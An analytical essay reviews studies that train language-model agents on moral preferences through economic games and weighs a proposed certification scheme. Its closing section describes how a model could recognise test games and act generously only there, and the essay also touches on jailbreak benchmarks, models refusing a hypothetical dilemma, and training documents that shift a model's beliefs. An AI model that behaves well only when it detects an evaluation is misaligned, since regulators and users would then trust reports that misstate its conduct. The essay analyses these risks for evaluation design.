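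In the trust games, the selfish agent returned money in 55% of sessions, though it should never have done so. It returned money in 82% of sessions when this cost it 40 points and in 36% when it cost 10, whereas people return money less often when it costs them more. The moral agent returned money in every session of the trust game with T = 90, R = 50 and S = 10, where its κ gives it no reason to. In the ultimatum games, both agents refused most offers of 20 points and nearly all offers of 15, although neither agent's formula ever favours rejection. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent would refuse 20 points and get 10 instead only if its α were above 0.17, so the estimates near zero don't reflect this behaviour.

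The written reasoning in the examples may have contributed to the problem. If an agent plans to cooperate first and everyone follows its plan, nobody defects first, so its planned response to a defection has no moral effect. But the rule printed in the paper's template for the moral agent treats that response as having its full moral effect. In the 90/81/38/34 example, this rule leads to cooperating with a defector, while the formula leads to defecting. The moral agent cooperated after only 6% of defections, so the answers in the examples were probably right. But if the training data contained the same misprint, the model could not have reached those answers by following the reasoning.

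The agents' behaviour also depended on wording that should not have mattered. Lu and colleagues ran a check without cues about the agent's identity. The selfish agent returned money in 9% of trust-game sessions, much closer to its target than the 55% it reached with the cues. The moral agent accepted 86% of uneven offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 49% with the cues. Lu and colleagues described the effect of the cues as limited, but differences of this size would change what an agent earns, so a designer has to repeat the measurement with the exact instructions the finished product will use.

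### Rewarding the model for moral choices

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards, so it doesn't require a worked solution to every game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had a language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and trained it with rewards they had specified in advance. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff. The **utilitarian** reward, named after the moral theory that judges acts by their total benefit, was the sum of both players' payoffs. The **deontological** reward, named after theories that judge acts by whether they follow a duty, was a penalty for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round.

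These rewards lead to different behaviour towards a defector. In the Tilburg prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 65, 25, 90 and 10, cooperating with a defector gives the two players a total of 100 points, while defecting gives them 50. Within a single round, a utilitarian agent therefore learns to cooperate with someone who exploits it. The deontological penalty doesn't apply after a defection, so alone it gives the agent no reason to prefer either move. If the designer combines this penalty with the model's own payoff, the agent can protect itself. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could leave models more open to exploitation by selfish agents.

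Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training. A designer who starts from a model like o3-mini, which hardly ever cooperated in the Tilburg games, would need to do the same.

As in Lu and colleagues' work, the values come from theory. The utilitarian reward gives the other player's points the same weight as the model's own, which is far more weight than most participants in experiments give them. The designer also has to choose the size of the deontological penalty. She could replace the utilitarian sum with a measured β, but she would have to make sure it kept its meaning on the reward's scale, as the apple games and the happiness ratings showed.

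*MoralReason* (2025) criticises both projects for using a narrow set of games. It argues that Tennant and colleagues needed many training steps and tested their models on games similar to the ones used in training. It also says that both teams trained the output and ignored the reasoning. That criticism is unfair to Lu and colleagues, whose examples consist largely of reasoning, although their trained agents often failed to act on it.

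The game a model plays in training also seems to matter. *Pedagogical Games*, another experiment with explicit moral rewards, reports that training on repeated public goods games carried over to unrelated tasks, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not.

### Training what a model expects of people

Training meant to change a preference can also change what a model expects of others, and so how far it trusts them. All of Lu and colleagues' examples contained the same expectations, but neither agent kept them:

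| Share of others expected to | In the training examples | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 33% | 50% | 85% |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 28% | 50% | 80% |
| Cooperate after defection | 11% | 46% | 17% |

The moral agent's guesses resemble its own choices (98%, 89% and 6%), as if training it to cooperate had also made it expect cooperation. In Tilburg, only 31% of participants cooperated in response to cooperation. An agent that expects 80% to do so will take risks whose losses fall on its owner, whatever its value of κ.

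*Social Priors* worked in the other direction, training models on beliefs and then observing how they treated people. Another model wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, and the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set. All four sets describe the same uses of AI chatbots but give the users different motives. In the prosocial set, for example, a researcher reviews the literature to make its findings accessible to others. In the antisocial set, she does it to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence. In the third set, people want to advance their own careers honestly, and in the fourth they just want to finish the task.

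The training changed how the models expected other people to behave. In a trust game with no information about the other player's past, prosocial models expected more money back than antisocial models, and they sent more to unfamiliar people. Models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. The researchers point out that published reports on how people use and misuse AI may enter the training data of later models, so developers could change these expectations unintentionally.

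But expected returns don't fully explain the effect. In one comparison, antisocial models sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a player who had kept nearly everything in ten earlier exchanges. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, although the other player would still keep the rest. A player who cared only about the expected return would have sent the same amount in both cases. The models' reaction looks more like negative reciprocity, since it depended on whether a person had chosen to be unkind.

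Models with similar expectations also made different choices when the user had a good record. After ten exchanges in which a user of an AI assistant had repaid the money, both the prosocial and antisocial models expected to get back about $15 if they sent $10, but the prosocial models sent about $8.60, more than twice as much as the antisocial ones. Prosocial models also gave more to such users in a dictator game, where the recipient could not return anything, although the antisocial models' gifts varied considerably between training runs. Training an agent to be wary of fraud might therefore also make it less generous to honest customers.

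Some of these results may be specific to Qwen. When the researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 3.1, another open model, the prosocial version again sent more to a stranger than the antisocial version did ($3.40 against $1.10). But it expected slightly less back ($12.60 against $13.20), so it can't have sent more because it expected a larger repayment. The antisocial OLMo also sent more to the device than to a person with the same bad record, but the difference was much smaller ($3.50 against $1.50).

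A designer can put current figures in the prompt, such as how many of the last 100 buyers paid on time, instead of training expectations into an agent. She can then update them when buyers change, without retraining the model. She would still need to test how the agent uses the figures, because the prosocial and antisocial models sent different amounts to people with identical records.

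## Testing whether the transfer worked

After training, a designer can test her agent on tasks that are more and more unlike the examples it learned from. The later tests are harder to pass and show more:

| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| New payoffs in the training game | The agent learned more than a list of answers |
| The same payoffs in other words | It responds to payoffs more than to phrasing |
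| Other games | It learned a preference, and not only a way to play one game |
| Realistic tasks | The preference affects the kind of decision the agent will make for its owner |
| Real people as partners | The agent still does what its owner intended once people react to it |

A researcher should work out what the formula predicts before each test, because almost any result can look moral or selfish in hindsight. She also needs the original model's results for comparison, since GPT-4o cooperated nearly all the time before any moral training.

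### New payoffs, other words and other games

Lu and colleagues trained their selfish and moral agents only on prisoner's dilemmas. One of the six Tilburg dilemmas is an especially good test of the moral agent, because a Kantian should not simply cooperate in it. Each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Mutual cooperation therefore gives the pair 90 points, but a single defection gives them 100. A Kantian who is equally likely to play either role does best if exactly one of the two players defects. With a κ of 0.5 and the expectations from the training examples, four possible plans score:

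| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Defect first; answer cooperation with defection, and defection with cooperation | 39.91 |
| Cooperate first; always defect second | 39.89 |
| Cooperate first; answer cooperation with cooperation, and defection with defection | 33.68 |
| Always defect | 23.25 |

The moral agent passed the test when the researchers left out the cues about its identity, choosing the top plan every time. Before training, GPT-4o had cooperated first in 94% of sessions and repaid cooperation in 90%, so a leftover habit of cooperating can't explain the result. This result is the best evidence that the training taught the model part of the formula. With the cues, however, the agent failed the test. It cooperated first in 90% of sessions, repaid cooperation in 32% and cooperated after a defection in 38%.

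The trust games gave a similar result. In the four where returning money raises the pair's total, the moral agent always returned it, with or without the cues. In the other two, its κ gives it no reason to return anything, but it returned money in 30% and 100% of sessions with the cues, and in 0% and 16% without them.

The selfish agent still rejected low offers in the ultimatum games after the cues were removed. It accepted an offer of 20 points out of 100 in only 4% of sessions and never accepted 15.

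### Self-driving cars

For a test outside economic games, Lu and colleagues used two studies that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016. In one of them, a self-driving car carries the respondent and either a family member or a coworker towards 20 pedestrians. It can swerve, which kills the passengers, or stay on course, which kills the pedestrians. Respondents rated which action was more appropriate, then rated how likely they were to buy a car programmed to do each. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them that the experiment was hypothetical. Each model then answered 200 times, and the average ratings out of 100 were:

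| Question | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving more lives is appropriate (family) | 60 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Saving more lives is appropriate (coworker) | 66 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Would buy the car that saves more lives (family) | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Would buy the car that saves more lives (coworker) | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Would buy the car that protects passengers (family) | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
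| Would buy the car that protects passengers (coworker) | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

*Homo economicus* would buy the car that protects its passengers, since it is one of them, but the selfish agent almost completely rejected that car. Lu and colleagues interpret the drop from 88 to 20 in the middle rows as self-interest responding to personal stakes, but the agent's own life is at stake in both cases, and its formula gives no weight to relatives. The reported standard deviation is the largest possible for an average of 20, so the agent must have answered 100 in a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest.

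The moral agent's answers fit its formula. If every car swerves, two of the 22 people die instead of 20, so someone who could be any of them is much safer. But GPT-4o gave similar answers before the training, so the test can't show that the training produced them.

Chen and colleagues write that the moral agent tracked people's moral judgements more closely than the other two models did, but the paper's figures don't support this. Of the 12 average answers in the two studies, GPT-4o was closest to people on six, the moral agent on three and the selfish agent on one. The three models tied on the other two.

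### Two sellers setting prices

Price setting is closer to what a commercial agent would do. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, two agents sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every round they see past prices and profits, write notes to themselves, and set a new price. The demand formula gives two reference prices, $1.47 if each seller charges what is best for itself given the other's price, and $1.93 if they set prices together as a monopolist would.

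By the same formula, each seller earns about $34 per round when both charge $1.93 and about $22 when both charge $1.47. If one charges $1.47 and the other charges $1.93, the cheaper seller earns about $37 and the other earns $12. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices when the sellers cooperate.

The researchers used two prompts, and both made long-run profit the top priority. One told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that lower prices sell more. The table gives average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds:

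| Sellers | "Protect profit" prompt | "Explore" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two selfish agents | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two moral agents | $1.64 | $1.44 |
| Selfish agent facing a moral one | $1.66 | $1.48 |
| Moral agent facing a selfish one | $1.68 | $1.49 |

Chen and colleagues' essay describes this experiment differently from the paper. They write that the selfish agent "settles at monopoly pricing", but in the paper two selfish agents got only 56% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also write that GPT-4o sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, but in the paper its prices never exceeded the monopoly level. The paper is the safer source because it gives the prices.

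In both accounts, the moral agents charge less than the selfish ones. That is good for customers, but it is the opposite of what the formula predicts. A Kantian seller chooses the price that would earn it the most if the other seller charged the same, which is $1.93. In a single round, two sellers with a κ of 0.5 would settle at about $1.71, and two selfish sellers at $1.47. Selfish sellers can also keep prices high over many rounds if each fears that the other will respond to a price cut, so their $1.73 is unsurprising. But nothing in the formula explains why two moral agents would drop to $1.44. Lu and colleagues call this price consistent with a Kantian preference for what everyone could do. That would make sense if "everyone" included the customers, but in the formula it includes only the two sellers.

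Something other than the intended preference therefore seems to have lowered the prices. The model may have learned from the word "moral" in its instructions to do what sounds decent, or the training may have made it less responsive to the profit prompt. A designer who looked only at the prices would count this as a success, then be surprised by the model's behaviour in a task where κ and decency conflict.

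Another problem is that an agent's effect on customers can depend on which agents its competitors use. With the profit prompt, the moral agent charged slightly more when facing a selfish agent than when facing another moral one. Lu and colleagues observed that the moral agent seldom changed its price after settling on one, and suggest this let the selfish agent keep its own price high too. They ran each pairing at most three times with each prompt, so small differences may be due to chance.

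### Safety benchmarks without a control

Lu and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned agent on four standard safety benchmarks. The first combined 100 harmful requests with **jailbreaks**, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and scored how well the model resisted the most effective tenth of them. The second used questions that invite stereotyped answers, and its unambiguous questions came with enough information to answer correctly. The third used 500 harmless requests containing alarming words, and the fourth used questions with short factual answers.

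| Test | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on unambiguous bias items | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy on short facts | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The jailbreak result is remarkable for a model trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas, as it comes close to the 0.88 of o1, an OpenAI model that had dedicated safety training. Lu and colleagues conclude that their method generalises beyond strategic settings. Chen and colleagues credit "Kantian fine-tuning" with the gain, but Lu and colleagues refer only to "the fine-tuned model" and don't specify whether they mean the moral agent or the selfish one.

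The researchers would have needed a control to show that the moral content caused the resistance to jailbreaks, such as GPT-4o trained on 400 arithmetic problems with the same layout and style of reasoning. Neither publication reports one. The selfish agent they had already trained was an almost ideal control, because it learned from examples of the same length and form. If the selfish agent also resisted jailbreaks, the moral formula would not be the cause, but neither publication gives separate scores for the selfish and moral agents.

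Training on any narrow set of examples can change a model in unrelated ways. Chen and colleagues cite Jan Betley and others' finding that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave much more widely. That finding makes it believable that moral training has a broad effect, but it also makes a control essential. A model might even seem safer because training made it worse at following unusual prompts, including many jailbreaks.

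Differences in testing method could also account for part of the gains over GPT-4o. The paper explains how the researchers tested the fine-tuned model, but not whether they tested the other models themselves or copied published scores. For the harmless requests and the short facts, the GPT-4o scores are for a version that reasoned step by step before answering.

### When moral conduct costs money

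A preference is only useful to a designer if the agent acts on it even when doing so lowers its own payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated games that test this. The games keep the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game but add a story in which cooperating is the ethical choice. In these stories, two business partners choose whether to report their earnings honestly or cheat, two AI companies choose whether to respect or violate their users' privacy, and two manufacturers choose whether to make a cleaner product or a cheaper one. MoralSim also includes a neutral version without a story.

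Nine models played against a partner who always cooperated and one who always defected. In some runs, a player whose earnings fell too low was eliminated. The first two columns below give the average cooperation rate, which in the public goods game is the share of its money the model contributed. The last two are rough estimates for the versions with a story, calculated from how often each model matched its partner's previous move. A match means the model cooperated with the first partner or defected against the second.

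| Model | No story | Moral story | Story, partner always cooperates | Story, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 82% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 53% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 26% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% | 14% | 2% |

All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral story, but none cooperated consistently. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may cooperate at different rates. But no formula based only on money could have described how any of the nine behaved in both versions of the game.

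MoralSim scores cooperation as moral even when the partner always defects. GPT-4o mini scored highest, but it cooperated almost as much with a partner who cheated as with one who cooperated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower because it cooperated much less with the partner who cheated, which many owners would prefer. In the rounds in which a model could be eliminated, GPT-4o always earned enough to survive when the game was presented without a story, but it did so in only 54% of them when there was a story, and an agent that behaved like this would soon get a business into trouble.

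The privacy story also shows that α and β leave out harm to third parties. A company that violates privacy alone gets 75% of the new users, and if both companies respect privacy they get 50% each. With those payoffs, an agent whose competitor respects privacy will do the same only if its β is at least 0.5. But β measures guilt about being ahead of the competitor. The people whose data the company misuses don't appear in the formula, so an agent with a lower β would violate their privacy however much it harmed them. A designer who wants the agent to avoid such harm has to add a term for it or a rule against it.

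### How people treat a cooperative machine

All the tests so far used computer programs as partners. People may respond differently to an agent once they know it is a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person, but they repaid its cooperation less often than they repaid a person's.

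How people treat cooperative machines may depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found that American participants exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative people, while participants in Japan treated the two about equally. The study covered only two countries, so it can't show what causes the difference or how common either pattern is.

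A small drop in how often people repay kindness can be expensive. In the Tilburg prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 65, 25, 90 and 10, 31% of second players repaid cooperation and 3% cooperated after a defection. At those rates, a first player expects:

cooperate: 0.31 × 65 + 0.69 × 10 = 27.1

defect: 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 25 = 27.0

A first player loses nothing on average by cooperating when the second player is human and believes the first player is too. If people repaid a machine's cooperation only half as often as they repay a human's, the machine would earn 18.5 points per game by cooperating, over 8 fewer than by defecting. An agent that cooperates first because of its κ would keep cooperating anyway, and its owner would bear the loss.

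Correcting the agent's expectations would fix only part of this. The experiments measured people's guilt and reciprocity in exchanges where both sides could feel guilty or grateful. If people feel less guilt towards a machine, an agent with an average human β will give them the usual share and get less than that back. An agent with reciprocity added would also punish unkind acts. If many people are a little less kind to machines, it could start punishing ordinary customers, who might then treat it even worse.

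A designer can find out whether the transfer worked only by testing the agent with paid participants who know they are dealing with an AI and, if it acts for a person, know that too. She should record how often participants cooperate in return when the agent cooperates, and how much its owner earns, then compare both with the results of people bargaining for themselves. If the results differ between countries, she can give the agent different expectations in each. The owner should decide whether to change β as well, because people's readiness to exploit a machine doesn't show how fair the owner wants to be.

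### Certification by economic games

Chen and colleagues propose basing official certificates on tests like these. An accredited evaluator would get controlled access to an AI system, while its developer kept the code, weights and training data private. The evaluator would have the system play games related to its job, estimate its preferences, run it in simulations with other agents, and report whether it met a recognised standard. For example, a pricing agent would play repeated pricing games, and an agent that manages other people's money would play trust games with varying temptations. Chen and colleagues compare this to the stress tests that regulators use for banks.

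Each certificate would apply to one model version with a particular system prompt, set of tools, field of use and set of permitted decisions. If the developer changed the model, prompt, tools or field of use, the certificate would lapse or the system would need a new test. In the lighter version of the scheme, if a system later caused harm, a court would presume that a developer who had passed, documented the tests and disclosed information about the reward model had not been negligent, unless someone proved otherwise. In the stricter version, developers of high-impact systems would have to buy insurance, and Chen and colleagues expect insurers to demand certificates.

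They anticipate that a firm might add software that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly. To prevent this, evaluators would choose new payoffs, wordings and settings for each test from an enormous number of combinations. Evaluators would also look for fair choices that stay the same whatever the payoffs, which Chen and colleagues see as a warning sign. The law would treat software that detects the test like the devices with which some carmakers cheated in emissions tests.

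These safeguards would catch a crude cheat, but probably not a careful one. New payoffs stop a firm from memorising answers, but Lu and colleagues' method can train a model to calculate the answers. A firm could use it to build a model that follows a generous formula whenever a task looks like a game and bargains hard otherwise. In the test, its choices would vary with the payoffs as the evaluator expects. A model may also recognise the famous games without anyone planning it, and a law against cheating devices would be hard to apply in that case because nobody installed one.

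A test that flags choices that don't change with the payoffs could also penalise honest systems. An agent that holds deposits should return them however much it could gain by keeping them, so its choices in a trust game ought to stay the same when the payoffs change. An evaluator would have to decide in advance which jobs call for a fixed rule and which call for a trade-off.

A bigger problem is that the estimated preferences may not predict anything that matters. Chen and colleagues cite the price experiment as a test of this. In that experiment, a regulator who knew only the two agents' κ would have expected the moral agents to charge more than the selfish ones, but they charged less. She would have learned more from the simulated market than from the estimate. One remedy is to make evaluators publish their predictions before each simulation, so that everyone can see when a profile predicts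 wrongly.

Certifying a single agent also gives evaluators little information about markets, because prices depend on which agents interact. Evaluators could test an agent against a range of rivals, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a competitor can replace its agent the day after the test.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If an agent returns the money in all 50 sessions of a trust game, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it keeps the money less than about 6% of the time. Over 10,000 deals, that would still allow almost 600 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 sessions without a failure. The evaluator would also need to repeat the test for every new prompt, because changing only the instructions raised GPT-4o's cooperation after a defection from 2% to 95%.

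The legal advantage for certified developers makes these errors more serious. If a certified agent overcharges or cheats people, the victims would have to prove that its developer was negligent, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. A legislature could reduce this risk by starting with the insurance requirement and adding the presumption only after certificates had been shown to predict which agents cause harm.
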